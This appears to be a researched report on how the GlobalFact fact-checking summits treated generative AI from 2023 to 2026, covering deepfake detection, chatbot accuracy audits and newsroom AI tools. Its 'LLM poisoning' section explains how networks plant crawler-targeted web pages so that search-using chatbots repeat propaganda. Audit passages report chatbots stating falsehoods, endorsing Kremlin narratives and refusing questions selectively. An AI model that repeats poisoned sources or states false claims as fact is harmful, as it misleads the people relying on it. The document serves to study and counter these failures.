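# The GlobalFact fact-checking summits and generative AI, 2023 to 2026

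## How GlobalFact and International Fact-Checking Day work

GlobalFact is the annual conference of the world's fact-checkers, the journalists and researchers who examine the evidence for and against claims already in circulation, such as a politician's statistic or a viral video, and publish verdicts with their sources. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) organises the conference and also runs International Fact-Checking Day every April 2. The network belongs to the Poynter Institute, a nonprofit in St. Petersburg, Florida, that trains journalists. Generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, audio or video on request) has been a recurring subject of both events since 2023.

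The first summit took place in a London classroom in 2014, and the IFCN followed in 2015. By mid-2026 the Duke Reporters' Lab, a research centre at Duke University that takes a yearly census of the field, counted 437 active fact-checking projects in 116 countries and 70 languages. That is 27 fewer than the 2024 record but more than the 419 counted in 2020, according to Jacobson (2026), in *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*. In 2025, thirty outlets stopped publishing and ten began.

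### The Code of Principles

The IFCN's influence on fact-checking comes from certifying organisations, though it publishes no fact checks itself. It verifies whether a fact-checking organisation meets its Code of Principles. Organisations that pass become signatories and may show a badge on their websites.

Signatories commit to nonpartisanship, honest corrections, and openness about their sources, funding and methods. These five principles have 31 criteria, and many of those listed in the IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles* are quite specific. A signatory must check the key elements of a claim against more than one named source, unless only one relevant source exists. It must present the evidence that seems to support a claim as well as the evidence against it. An independent organisation must name every funder that supplies 5% or more of its revenue. Organisations under the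 editorial control of a state, a party or a politician cannot join, but the IFCN can admit an organisation that takes state money if an assessor finds a clear separation between the funding and editorial decisions.

None of the criteria concerns AI. On a plain reading, the rule about sources still limits how a signatory can use a chatbot, because readers must be able to repeat the work and cannot do that if the chatbot's answer has no named source.

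Under the terms in October 2025, an organisation applies by paying a non-refundable US$200 and filling in a long form, which the IFCN publishes if the application succeeds. An outside assessor who knows journalism in the applicant's region, paid US$350 by the IFCN, reviews the evidence and recommends approval or rejection. At least six members of the IFCN's advisory board must then vote in favour. Many board members work for fact-checking organisations and cannot vote on their own organisation's application. A rejected applicant can appeal to the board, or pay again and go before a different assessor. Signatories must renew their status every year.

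Start-ups cannot apply, but many established outlets do. Dubawa (2024), a Nigerian fact-checking organisation, reported when the process reopened that the IFCN had received a record 61 new applications in 2023 and had stopped taking more until it worked through them.

The public file on the Press Trust of India, an Indian news agency, gives an idea of what an assessment involves. The agency applied in March 2023 with three dedicated fact-checkers and 194 fact checks published over 14 months. Applicants must have published at least one a week for six months, or for a year in countries that already have five or more signatories. Kaur, in *Press Trust of India*, reviewed the agency's answers, which were largely descriptions of its own practice and links to its website, and recommended acceptance about two weeks later. The assessment checks policies and habits more than whether particular verdicts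 were right. According to the IFCN's *International Fact Checking Network fact checkers code of principles* (2021), verification reflects an organisation's record at the date of application, and readers should not take it as an endorsement of anything further.

The badge matters commercially because Facebook said it would accept only signatories of the IFCN's Code as outside fact-checkers. The IFCN launched the Code in September 2016 and began vetting signatories in January 2017, after Facebook's announcement. Logically, once Britain's largest fact-checking company, with 200 staff, lost major social media contracts after the IFCN did not renew its certification, partly because of a fact-checking deal with an Indian state government. By July 2025 the company had gone into administration, a British insolvency procedure, according to *In Rio, fact-checkers faced their moment of truth* (Nyariki,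 2025), citing The Times.

### How the summit comes together

Much of the GlobalFact programme comes from outside proposals. For the 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro, GlobalFact ran an open call that closed in late January, five months before the event. Applicants could propose a workshop, talk, panel or ten-minute "show and tell" for one of several topic tracks. The AI track covered generative AI, automated fact-checking and chatbots. Other tracks covered technology policy, climate change, disinformation campaigns and financial sustainability, and a broader category included media literacy, audience engagement and other topics. Speakers had to attend in person, and those who could not afford the trip could apply to a travel fund for help.

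Under that call's rules, organisers picked finalists and asked fact-checkers and the public to vote on them. A committee from the IFCN, its advisory board and Poynter then made the final choice based on popularity, quality, relevance and feasibility, and kept the right to change the agenda. So the amount of AI on the programme partly reflects what fact-checkers offer to talk about and want to hear, and partly what the committee thinks they need. Keynote speakers come by invitation.

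The IFCN runs GlobalFact with local partners. In Seoul the partner was SNUFactCheck, a centre at Seoul National University, and in Sarajevo it was the Bosnian civic group Zašto ne. The partners in Rio were the Brazilian fact-checking organisations Aos Fatos, Estadão Verifica, Lupa and UOL Confere. In Vilnius they were the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), which is an association of European fact-checkers, the Baltic news site Delfi and the Lithuanian public broadcaster LRT.

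Partners have become more important as funding has shrunk. The IFCN sells tickets to the public and seeks sponsors, and it was still looking for sponsors less than three months before the Rio summit (Poynter, 2025). A year later, the IFCN's director, Angie Drobnic Holan, opened the Vilnius summit by saying that the budget was the smallest in years. She credited Delfi and the EFCSN with filling part of the gap and invited the technology platforms that had stayed away to come back (Poynter, 2026).

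The Vilnius summit offered more than 50 sessions, according to Poynter's *Nina Jankowicz, Jane Lytvynenko and Peter Erdelyi to lead GlobalFact* (2026). The summit included talks, workshops, a town hall on the IFCN and regional meetings for fact-checkers from each part of the world. The regional meetings in Rio were private, so published accounts probably omit some of the franker exchanges. Between summits, the IFCN runs monthly webinars called GlobalFact Virtual.

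The Global Fact-Checking Awards closed the Vilnius summit. The four prizes were for collaboration, creative format, impact and a "gold standard" of fact-checking. Two went to investigations that involved AI. The Danish organisation TjekDet won for working with three other newsrooms to trace the owner of a large deepfake pornography site, and Nigeria's International Centre for Investigative Reporting and its FactCheckHub won for exposing AI-assisted Ponzi schemes (EFCSN, 2026).

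Attendance is hard to compare from year to year, because the published figures mix seats, registrations and online viewers. For Seoul, Poynter (2023) reported more than 500 in-person registrations, from 75 countries, and more than 900 online. Three weeks later, Holan (2023), in *Reimagining Factually after GlobalFact 10*, put the combined total at more than 1,500 people from 80 countries. Rio was smaller because its venue was smaller. Nyariki gives about 350 seats, compared with roughly 500 at earlier editions, and 444 combined in-person and online registrations.

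Attendance counts for Vilnius conflict. The IFCN and the EFCSN both say more than 300 people came, while *GlobalFact 2026* (Nuval, 2026), written for the Philippine organisation VERA Files, gives more than 500 participants from 80 countries. The lower count is safer, because organisers have little reason to understate their own turnout, and the figures of 500 and 80 had already appeared in an advance notice in February (EFCSN, 2026).

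AI seems to have become a bigger topic at GlobalFact between 2023 and 2026. After the Seoul summit, none of the eight conference stories in Holan's newsletter had AI in its headline. A year later, in Sarajevo, AI was among the hottest topics, according to the Taiwan FactCheck Center's *【Global Fact 11】生成式AI助力 打造更強查證聊天機器人* (2024), an article on fact-checking chatbots. Sixty fact-checking organisations jointly launched a chatbot at the Rio summit, the Nigerian site RoundCheck reported. In Vilnius, AI came up in almost every session, according to the EFCSN's *In Vilnius, fact-checkers double down on collaboration at GlobalFact 2026* (2026).

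| Summit | Dates | Hosts | Attendance | One AI item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul 2023 | June 28–30 | IFCN, SNUFactCheck | More than 500 registered in person, more than 900 online | No AI headline among the eight stories in the IFCN's newsletter |
| Sarajevo 2024 | June 26–28 | IFCN, Zašto ne | Roughly 500, the IFCN's general figure for editions before Rio | Factly, of India, presented its AI platform Tagore |
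| Rio de Janeiro 2025 | June 25–27 | IFCN, four Brazilian fact-checking organisations | About 350 seats; 444 registered in person and online | Launch of the Global Fact-Check Chatbot |
| Vilnius 2026 | June 17–19 | IFCN, EFCSN, Delfi, LRT | More than 300 (IFCN); more than 500 (VERA Files) | Full Fact, of Britain, presented a benchmark for the accuracy of AI assistants |

The IFCN has sometimes named host cities well in advance. It announced Sarajevo and Rio together in September 2023, through Poynter (2023). The EFCSN's account of the Vilnius summit mentions a GlobalFact 14 in 2027 but does not name a host city.

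Most accounts of the summits come from participants. Jacobson writes for PolitiFact, which, like the IFCN, belongs to Poynter. The EFCSN co-organised the Vilnius summit, and a VERA Files editor spoke on one of its panels. Such participants are reliable sources on who spoke and what they announced, but they have less reason to report that a session lacked substance or that a demonstrated tool did not work.

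### International Fact-Checking Day

The Day falls on April 2 because April 1 is April Fools' Day. The IFCN says it launched the event in 2016. The Associated Press' *It’s International Fact-Checking Day. Refresh your AI identification skills* (2026) counts the 2026 edition as the tenth, which would make April 2017 the first. These could both be right if the IFCN announced the Day in 2016 and first held it in 2017. The Day has no central event like GlobalFact. It consists mostly of commentaries that Poynter commissions from fact-checkers around the world, along with webinars and a yearly survey.

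AI first appeared in those commentaries in 2023, months after ChatGPT's release. Two journalists at Newtral, a Spanish fact-checking organisation, warned that the chatbot's fluent answers make it look like a large database, when it is a language system that predicts the next word. This process does not check whether the resulting sentence is true. Poynter (2023) put the warning first in its round-up of insights from that year's International Fact-Checking Day.

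The 2024 essays, written by people who had built AI tools, were far more hopeful. Sohr and Piccato (2024), of the Argentine organisation Chequeado, acknowledged that fabricated images and videos had made the work harder. Their own system, Chequeabot, picks out statements worth checking, looks for earlier fact checks of the same claim, and transcribes speeches live. They reported that it had cut transcription time by 90% and that one person could now do what had taken six. They also named obstacles that most affect poorer countries, including the dominance of English in AI tools and the difficulty of hiring specialists.

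Dubbudu and Deshetti (2024) offered an answer to Newtral's worry in *AI can help fact-checking. We've already seen it*. Their organisation, Factly, works in English, Telugu and Kannada, and had spent a decade assembling databases of Indian public records. Factly built chatbots that draw on those databases rather than on a model's training data, and that link to their sources so fact-checkers can check the answers. One searches more than 300,000 published fact checks; others cover parliamentary records and government press releases. The two founders wrote that this had significantly reduced research time, but they gave no measurement and were describing their own product.

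In 2025, the focus of International Fact-Checking Day shifted from AI to money and intimidation. None of the five pieces that Poynter lists for April 2 that year mentions AI in its headline.

AI returned as a topic in 2026, this time as a threat. Olivia Sohr, who had co-written the Chequeado essay two years before, published *Three ways AI is making reliable information harder to find* through Poynter on April 3. It lists AI-generated content, chatbots that hallucinate (produce false statements as if they were fact) and shrinking newsrooms. Shrinking newsrooms are a different kind of harm, since they reduce the supply of accurate reporting without anyone publishing a falsehood. Holan said in the Vilnius speech that AI-generated summaries contribute to this by undercutting the business of the outlets that do the reporting. The Associated Press devoted its whole article for the Day to spotting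 AI-made images and cautioned readers that detection tools are sometimes wrong.

### The yearly survey

The IFCN also publishes its State of the Fact-Checkers report, which covers the previous calendar year, to coincide with the Day. For the latest edition, it surveyed its signatories in February 2026 and heard from 141 organisations in 71 countries, or 77.5% of signatories. The 2023 edition drew on 137 organisations in at least 69 countries.

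That is a high response rate, and no other questionnaire covers the finances, staffing and AI use of so many fact-checking organisations. But the answers are self-reported. In 2026, three quarters of respondents called themselves financially vulnerable or in crisis, which was their own judgement, not an audited figure. The answers about AI have the same weakness, since "using AI" can mean a custom system like Chequeabot or one reporter who sometimes uses a transcription program.

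The survey also misses well over half of the 437 projects in the Duke census, because it covers only signatories and the response rate implies that there are about 182 of them. The missing projects include the start-ups that cannot apply for certification. Outlets that closed during 2025 could not answer in February. Respondents were answering the body that certifies them and also awards grants to fact-checkers, so they had some reason to stress both their need and their good practice. Small changes between editions call for particular caution because, with 141 respondents, three percentage points amount to about four organisations.

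## AI as a source of falsehoods: deepfakes, scams and chatbot errors

At the Seoul summit in June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release, fact-checkers mostly discussed what generative AI might do. One speaker was Scott Hale, an Oxford researcher who also leads research at Meedan, a nonprofit that builds software for fact-checkers. Meedan (2023) announced that he would explain how developers build and train models like ChatGPT, how ordinary users could accidentally spread falsehoods with them, and how malicious users could exploit them. Summer Chen, editor-in-chief of the Taiwan FactCheck Center, wanted AI companies to build safeguards into their tools, according to *Missed GlobalFact 10?* (2023), Logically Facts' long recap of the summit, which mentions no actual AI fakes.

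A year later, in Sarajevo, Jency Jacob, managing editor of the Indian fact-checking organisation BOOM, told a panel that voice clones made up more than 70% of the AI-generated disinformation in India's recent national election. A voice clone is a synthetic copy of a real person's voice, and it costs less to make than a convincing video. Jacob's figure does not show how common AI-generated disinformation was overall. The panellists considered AI the biggest challenge in checking elections, according to Rappler's *AI biggest challenge of fact-checking elections around the world* (2024).

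In 2025, the year of the Rio summit, people's growing habit of asking chatbots for facts became another worry. The British organisation Full Fact noted in *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025) that X users now commonly reply to a dubious post by asking Grok, the platform's chatbot, whether it is true. The 2026 Vilnius summit included panels on AI-assisted scams and on attempts to manipulate chatbots by planting false material on the web.

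### Checking a suspected deepfake

A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered recording that passes for a real one. The word became familiar across India in November 2023, when a clip from the Indian version of *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?* spread online. In the clip, the host appeared to ask a contestant how many farmers had benefited from a state government's loan waivers. The programme never included that question, and the host's voice did not match his lips. Twelve Indian fact-checking organisations, with forensic and academic partners, responded by setting up the Deepfakes Analysis Unit. Meta, which funds the unit, announced its support in *MCA's WhatsApp Helpline* (2024).

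When a member of the public sends an audio or video file to the unit's WhatsApp number, staff judge whether AI might have played a part. If they see no sign of AI but the content could still mislead, they pass it to the partner organisations for ordinary checking. If they suspect AI, they alert the partners and run the file through several detection programs. Raina (2024), the unit's head, writes in *Year of elections* that when at least three programs indicate manipulation, staff send the file to outside forensic specialists. They then publish a report and send it to the person who submitted the file.

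The unit uses several programs because each detects particular kinds of forgery. A program that looks for cloned voices can miss a swapped face, and programs trained on different data can disagree about the same file. Rajneil Kamath, founder of the partner organisation Newschecker, explained this in Sarajevo, where the unit won the award for best collaboration. He also warned against assuming that a suspicious video involves AI. Older tricks, such as splicing clips together or cutting out part of a speech, remained more common, and AI detectors cannot identify them. Some people had used a detector's results to make a conventionally doctored video look authentic.

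Kamath's remarks appear in an article for the Taiwan FactCheck Center by 何 (2024), *【Global Fact 11】歐、印對抗選舉假訊息 印度深偽項目奪創新合作獎*. The article also gives figures for the unit's first eleven weeks. By June 9, 2024, the unit had received 372 files, analysed 242 and published 24 detailed reports on those with the most news interest, risk or views. The IFCN's *Maria Ressa electrifies GlobalFact* (2024), a newsletter from July 8, gives different figures of 500 items analysed and 14 reports. A later count could explain the higher number of items but not the lower number of reports. The Taiwanese figures are probably more reliable because they cover exact dates. On either count, fewer than one item in ten led to a detailed report.

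Detection programs are AI models that developers train on many genuine and synthetic recordings until they can recognise the statistical traces that distinguish the two. A new generator may leave different traces, so a detector can miss its output until the developers gather fresh examples and retrain it. A voice detector trained mostly on English also has little basis for judging what natural speech sounds like in a Philippine language. Nuval reports that media organisations from poorer countries raised both problems in Vilnius. Background noise or music can also hide the traces, as both Jacob and Raina found with audio from the Indian election.

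Andrew Dudfield, Full Fact's head of AI, said in Sarajevo that his team sometimes could not tell whether a recording was synthetic, even after consulting experts and running it through detectors. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) advises investigative journalists to treat detection as an estimate of probability that informs an editor's judgement.

VERA Files, in the Philippines, has written a protocol that relies less on software. Celine Samson, its head of online verification, told the Vilnius summit that it emphasises traditional methods, such as looking for visual inconsistencies and consulting primary sources, and does not rely on detectors alone. A fact-checker who finds the original footage can see what was altered, whichever program made the change. This is harder with a voice clone, which may have no original. VERA Files also consults outside specialists, including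 the Indian unit.

Published fact checks suggest that this emphasis is common. The *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) from ImageWhisperer, an image-verification site, covers 2,189 claims that fact-checkers reviewed between January and March 2026. It lists AI detection tools as the method for 274 claims and source verification for 1,268. AI was involved in 683 of the claims, so detection tools were the listed method for at most 40% of those.

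### Scams and pornography

Scams took up several sessions in Vilnius. Fact-checkers from Germany, India, Iraq and Mongolia described AI-generated videos in which celebrities appear to recommend investments, and "digital arrests", in which criminals pose as police on a call and frighten the victim into paying. EFCSN reports a panel estimate that losses in India alone reached $48 billion in a year. It does not give a source or say how much of the loss involved AI, so the figure is weak evidence about AI fraud.

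Adrianus Warmenhoven, a cybersecurity adviser for the software company NordVPN, said in Vilnius that a fake only had to be "good enough" for a scam to work, and that in his view undetectable fakes had already arrived. His employer sells security products, but his point about quality is plausible, since a fraudster can approach thousands of people and needs to fool only a few.

Few published fact-checks are about scams. In ImageWhisperer's sample, fraud was the likely motive behind 61 claims, or under 3%, compared with 53% for political manipulation. Fact-checkers may see few scams because many arrive as targeted advertisements or private messages. Cybersecurity specialists in Vilnius proposed that fact-checkers expose the false content while technical experts dismantle the websites and accounts behind it.

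Deepfake pornography fits the usual work of fact-checking even less well. It harms the person shown whether or not viewers believe the images, so a verdict of "false" does little for the victim. TjekDet's prize-winning investigation instead pursued a site's owner. TjekDet worked with the Danish newspaper Politiken, the investigative group Bellingcat and Canada's public broadcaster, CBC, using publicly available information to follow the trail from Denmark to Canada. According to EFCSN, of which TjekDet is a member, the investigation contributed to the site's closure. This is one of the few concrete results reported at the summits for work on AI-made content.

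### False answers from chatbots

Chatbots can mislead people without anyone forging a recording. Researchers usually audit them by asking several chatbots the same questions about claims already known to be true or false, then grading the answers against the evidence.

Full Fact made chatbot testing part of its routine in February 2026. Shortly before publishing a fact check, its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and several versions of Google's Gemini a neutral question about the claim, then asked again after publication. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after it. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model all identified a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake, labelling genuine footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated.

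Google objected that Full Fact had tested out-of-date models through a channel for developers. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, from what was then Google's latest generation, appears in nine of the 39 errors. Google also said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims in a retest, but this was after Full Fact had contacted the company, when Gemini could probably find the published fact checks. OpenAI's objection is stronger, because Full Fact had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images and videos themselves, and a chatbot may be unable to open such links. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so an error rate can't be calculated from the 39 errors.

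Other audits do report rates, but they measure different things. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists at European and other public broadcasters graded more than 3,000 answers about the news. Almost half had at least one significant issue, such as poor sourcing or missing context, and a fifth had major accuracy problems. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. NewsGuard, which sells reliability ratings of news sites, tests the tools on falsehoods already in circulation, so the 35% is not an error rate for everyday questions.

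Researchers at Stanford and other institutions asked 15 AI models to predict which of six labels PolitiFact had given each of more than 6,000 claims. The models performed poorly on their own but did better with curated evidence, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. Fact-checkers have an interest in that result because they produce such evidence.

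Answers can also vary with a chatbot's country of origin. In Vilnius, Hyrije Mehmeti, an editor at the Kosovan fact-checking organisation Hibrid.info, presented a comparison of ChatGPT, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and Alice, from the Russian company Yandex. Her group gave all three the same prompts. ChatGPT and DeepSeek were the most accurate and consistent, with occasional errors. Alice refused more often, showed more ideological bias and sometimes answered in Russian, especially on sensitive topics. The user's location could also affect an answer's tone, language and narrative. Jacobson's report on the presentation gives no scores or number of prompts, so the size of these differences is unclear.

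A similar study supports the finding about Alice. Euronews (2026) reported that the research group Policy Genome asked six chatbots seven questions about Russian propaganda narratives and found that the language of the question affected the answers. The study's author wrote in the Kyiv Independent that Alice endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its Russian answers and refused to answer 86% of the English questions. Each percentage represents six of seven questions, so this large contrast comes from a very small sample.

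A model's national origin does not fully explain how it rates world leaders. The peer-reviewed *Do language models favor their home countries?* examined four leading models and found that DeepSeek favoured China but also rated some Western leaders highly.

These audits use different questions, models and definitions of an error, which makes them hard to compare or repeat. Partly for this reason, Full Fact is developing its AI Trust Benchmark, which is meant to test systematically whether AI services are accurate, transparent, timely, consistent and responsible in the information they provide. Full Fact argues that no independent body currently does this in the public interest.

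### LLM poisoning

LLM poisoning is an attempt to make chatbots, which run on large language models (LLMs), repeat falsehoods. According to Prishtina Insight's *Russian-fuelled propaganda in the Balkans teaching chatbots how to lie*, it begins when someone sets up crude websites and fills them with text meant for crawlers (programs that copy web pages automatically) rather than human readers.

From there the false claim can reach a chatbot's answer by two routes. A developer may include the copied pages in a new model's training data, and the model can then reproduce the claim as if it were common knowledge. This route is slow, and the planted text competes with everything else in the training data. Alternatively, a chatbot that searches the web while composing an answer may find the planted page and repeat the claim. This second route is much faster and should work best on subjects that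 reliable outlets have barely covered, such as local politics in a language with few speakers.

The example fact-checkers cite most is the Pravda network, a chain of websites that spreads pro-Russian narratives (unrelated to the Polish fact-checking association of the same name). NewsGuard warned that chatbots were repeating the network's claims, and InfoRadar (2025), a site of the Romanian defence ministry, relayed the warning. Hibrid.info found that the network was also reaching Albanian speakers, according to The Geopost's *Artificial intelligence as a tool of Russian propaganda in Kosovo’s electoral process*.

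There is better evidence that the flooding happens than that it works. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a British think tank, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek more than 300 questions about the war in Ukraine, in five languages. *AI chatbots are spewing Russian propaganda, study finds* (Desmarais, 2025) reports that almost one answer in five linked to Russian state sources, and that biased or malicious questions drew more such links. According to *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), ISD considers this important because chatbots now compete with search engines as a way to find news. A chatbot can link to a source without endorsing it, however, and an established state broadcaster is different from a junk site written for crawlers. ISD's result shows that chatbots use Russian state media, but not that anyone's flooding of the web caused this.

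Chatbots also differ in how credible their sources are. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and Ostermann (2025) tested four assistants on 100 claims about topics prone to misinformation. Perplexity used the most credible sources, while GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, cited unreliable sources more often on sensitive topics. Developers can therefore reduce the risk by changing how their products search and which sites they use.

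A direct test would compare a chatbot's answers before and after someone planted false pages. Full Fact's trial came close, but used accurate pages instead of false ones. Every chatbot that had misjudged the Ryanair picture corrected its answer after Full Fact published its article. In another case, a Gemini model supported a false statement about King Charles with links to fake news articles. New pages can evidently change answers quickly, and chatbots do not always distinguish reliable pages from fabricated ones. Poisoning through web search is therefore quite plausible, though there is much less evidence for poisoning through training data.

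### How much misinformation involves AI?

In the IFCN's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 49.6% of surveyed organisations called deepfakes and synthetic media a major challenge to their work, 42.3% called them a moderate one, and 7.3% called them a minor challenge or none at all. The survey does not show how this concern ranks against other problems, because deepfakes were not an option in the separate question about organisations' biggest challenges, where 89.1% chose funding.

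Each month, the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network, counts its members' fact-checking articles and calculates the share that concern AI-generated or AI-manipulated content. The Portugal News (2025) published the figures for July 2025. EDMO (2025) reported a record for October, and EDMO (2026) reported another for December. ImageWhisperer's worldwide figures are about twice as high.

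| Period | Source | Items involving AI | Share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | The Portugal News, from EDMO | 152 | 10% |
| October 2025 | EDMO | 210 of 1,722 | 12% |
| December 2025 | EDMO | 252 of 1,605 | 16% |
| January–March 2026 | ImageWhisperer | 683 of 2,189 | 31% |
| January–May 2026 | ImageWhisperer | 1,229 of 3,876 | 32% |
| May 2026 | ImageWhisperer | 94 of 379 | 25% |

Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. ImageWhisperer collects claims by searching a Google database of fact checks, and one of its search terms is "deepfake", which would raise the AI share. It favours English-language results, uses a Gemini model to classify them, and has far more claims aimed at South Asia than at Europe. EDMO counts articles, so it can count the same fake more than once if several members debunk it. On both measures, most of the falsehoods fact-checkers tackle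 still do not involve AI, which fits Kamath's observation about older tricks.

The AI share has also not risen steadily. *Old conspiracies and new technologies* (Cesarini, 2026) described a sharp increase in AI-generated manipulation in March 2026, during the war between the United States, Israel and Iran. This manipulation fell in April. EDMO (2026) suggested that it fell because there were fewer major crises and because OpenAI had discontinued its video app Sora. If that is right, the amount of AI-made misinformation depends heavily on the news and on which tools are easy to use.

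Full Fact's own numbers rose faster. It suspected AI in four of the fact checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025, though it warned that this was not a rigorous count. More recently, Full Fact said that AI-generated content made up nearly a quarter of everything it checks, and asked how many of these items cause harm. Counts of fact checks don't measure harm, because they leave out how many people saw or believed each fake. In a YouGov poll of British adults for Full Fact (2026), only 3% said they found it very easy to tell a genuine video from an AI-generated one. This measures people's confidence rather than their ability, and people who doubt a video may be less likely to fall for it.

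## What fact-checkers use AI for

Fact-checkers use AI in nearly every stage of their work. In the IFCN's survey for 2025, only 5.1% of organisations said they used no AI. Most of the tools help people find, sort and rework material. At the summits, fact-checkers have been much more doubtful about letting AI decide whether a claim is true.

### One claim through a newsroom

Few newsrooms can listen to every broadcast, so fact-checkers use transcription programs to turn recordings into searchable text. The text can help them find, for example, a minister's claim about road spending in a long radio interview. After the Rio summit, Nyariki reported that the Brazilian organisation Aos Fatos was offering Escriba, its multilingual transcription tool, free for a year to all IFCN signatories. Transcription errors are fairly easy to catch, because a fact-checker can replay the recording before quoting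 it.

Next, a claim detector scans the transcript and marks checkable statements, such as the one about roads, while skipping opinions and promises. Rubén Míguez Pérez, Newtral's chief technology officer, said in Sarajevo that two years earlier, building a detector had required a data scientist, but now anyone could do it with a ChatGPT prompt (Poynter, 2024). A newsroom that uses such a prompt won't know how many claims its detector misses unless people label a sample of sentences by hand and compare the results.

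In 2019, Full Fact's engineers adapted BERT, a Google model that analyses text rather than writing it, and trained it on tens of thousands of human annotations to recognise types of claim. The system processes more than 300,000 sentences a day, according to *The UK's fact-checkers are sending their AI to help Americans cover elections* (Nyariki, 2025). It can also rank claims by potential harm, based on how wrong a claim is, how believable it sounds and how likely it is to make people act. Fact-checkers decide what to investigate, but the ranking affects what they see first, so they may overlook a claim that the model wrongly scores as harmless. More than 40 organisations in over 30 countries have used Full Fact's tools.

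The newsroom then needs to find out whether anyone has already checked the claim. Politicians often repeat a claim in different words, which a simple text search would miss. Full Fact's newer generative models catch paraphrases that its older systems did not.

Prebunking at Scale, which the EFCSN demonstrated in Vilnius, also uses matching, but to spot false stories early, so that fact-checkers can publish an explanation before the stories spread widely. It analyses public social media posts in more than 30 languages. Demagog, in Poland, used it to counter posts that presented routine military registration as mobilisation for war. Newtral used it to track moon-landing hoaxes that resurfaced around the Artemis II mission. These examples, from the EFCSN's own account, show that members use the tool, but not whether the early explanations changed what anyone believed.

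The EFCSN's other project in Vilnius, Integrity Base, is a shared database meant to stop newsrooms from repeating one another's work. When a participating organisation publishes a fact check, the database copies the article automatically and AI adds descriptive labels. The system flags uncertain labels for the fact-checker to review. According to the EFCSN's *Integrity Base for the fact-checking community*, the database will cover verdicts, topics, countries, evidence, potential harms and the platforms where a claim appeared. The EFCSN had already built narrower databases for the 2024 European elections and for climate claims. The climate database drew on 25 organisations in 15 countries, according to the EFCSN's *Climate fact-checking database website now live* (2025).

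The EFCSN planned to launch Integrity Base in autumn 2026 but does not appear to have done so. In July, the EFCSN (2026) invited grant applications for work on what seems to be the same database, which it described as still under construction. It offered €860,000 in total to organisations that would contribute full articles from September 7 and correct the AI's labels. On November 23, the latest news on the EFCSN's home page did not mention a launch, though contributions may have begun on time.

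If nobody has checked the minister's claim, the fact-checker has to research it. Factly's chatbot on Indian government press releases could quickly find what the ministry had announced about roads. But press releases record what a government says it has done, so the fact-checker would still need budget documents or independent figures to find out what the government spent.

Fact-checkers also use AI to write and publish their work. In the survey for 2025, 55.5% of organisations used it for translation, 37.2% for producing images, video or audio, and 30.7% for writing or editing. Chequeado turns its articles into video scripts with AI, "always with a lot of human supervision", Olivia Sohr told Poynter (2025). Some fact-checkers also use AI to send corrections to people who saw the original falsehood, according to a conference presentation in Dortmund by Regina Cazzamatta of Finland's LUT University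 and colleagues, reported by Fengler (2026) in *Fact-checking*.

### Language tasks and knowledge tasks

Nikita Roy, a fellow at the International Center for Journalists, advised fact-checkers at the Sarajevo summit to use generative AI for language tasks, in which they supply the material and the model reworks it, such as translating an article, drafting a headline or summarising a PDF. She advised against knowledge tasks, in which they ask the model for facts from its training data. Fact-checkers can compare the result of a language task with the original, but they may have nothing to check a knowledge task's answer against.

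Holan repeated Roy's rule in March 2025, when she called AI a language tool and said it was not great at returning reliable research results. But in the survey for that year, research and information gathering was the most common use of AI, at 77.4% of organisations. These organisations weren't necessarily breaking the rule, because summarising a long report is both research and a language task, and the survey doesn't separate the two.

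Roy's distinction has become harder to apply now that many chatbots search the web. A chatbot that finds pages and summarises them does some of each task, and a fact-checker can open the pages it cites. The main risk is then that the chatbot chooses poor sources or misreports good ones. Web access had not solved the problem by 2025. According to *Fact-checking leaders discuss opportunities and pitfalls of AI* (Nyariki, 2025), the chatbots that did worse in NewsGuard's 2025 audit than a year earlier were by then answering every question and citing the web.

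Chatbots also differ in the kinds of source they use. The Berlin research centre Agora Digitale Transformation ran 675 news queries through five AI systems in Germany. ChatGPT and Perplexity mainly used journalism, while Claude, Gemini and Google's AI summaries relied more on government and civil society sources, according to a summary by EU DisinfoLab. Government sources can be excellent for official statistics, but they are a weak basis for checking a minister's claims about their own achievements.

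AI is not entirely reliable for language tasks either. *GauntletScore* (2026), a paper on automated fact-checking, cites an October 2026 test by the software company Vectara in which models summarised supplied documents. The latest models from four big developers, including OpenAI and Google, had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2%. Fact-checkers therefore need to compare even summaries with the originals. Roy's rule would be more useful if it limited AI to tasks where someone can check the result against a source, and required that check.

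### Can AI check a claim?

Andrew Dudfield, of Full Fact, went further in Sarajevo, arguing that AI cannot fact-check for journalists. He had reviewed Full Fact's past work and found that the vast majority of its checks involved "brand new information". Fact-checkers had to consult experts and compare sources, whereas AI tools draw on existing information. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) reports similar doubts from Full Fact's interviews with fact-checkers from 24 organisations, most of whom did not expect automated verification tools to come into use in the foreseeable future.

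Dudfield's argument depends on what counts as new. A minister may make a claim for the first time today even though the figures needed to check it have been public for months. A web-searching AI agent, which can carry out a series of steps by itself, could find those figures and compare them with the claim. Full Fact has automated some of this work. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of AI in journalism, lists Full Fact's "robochecking" tool, which checks claims against data from Britain's Office for National Statistics. Checking other claims depends on unpublished evidence, such as a witness's account or an expert's view of a new document, which no model can find by searching the web.

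The best evidence on how well AI performs in real conditions comes from Community Notes, a system on X where users write short corrections to misleading posts. A note appears publicly only if users with differing views rate it helpful. When X began letting AI draft notes in 2025, Dudfield warned that this risked losing the human judgement that fact-checking depends on.

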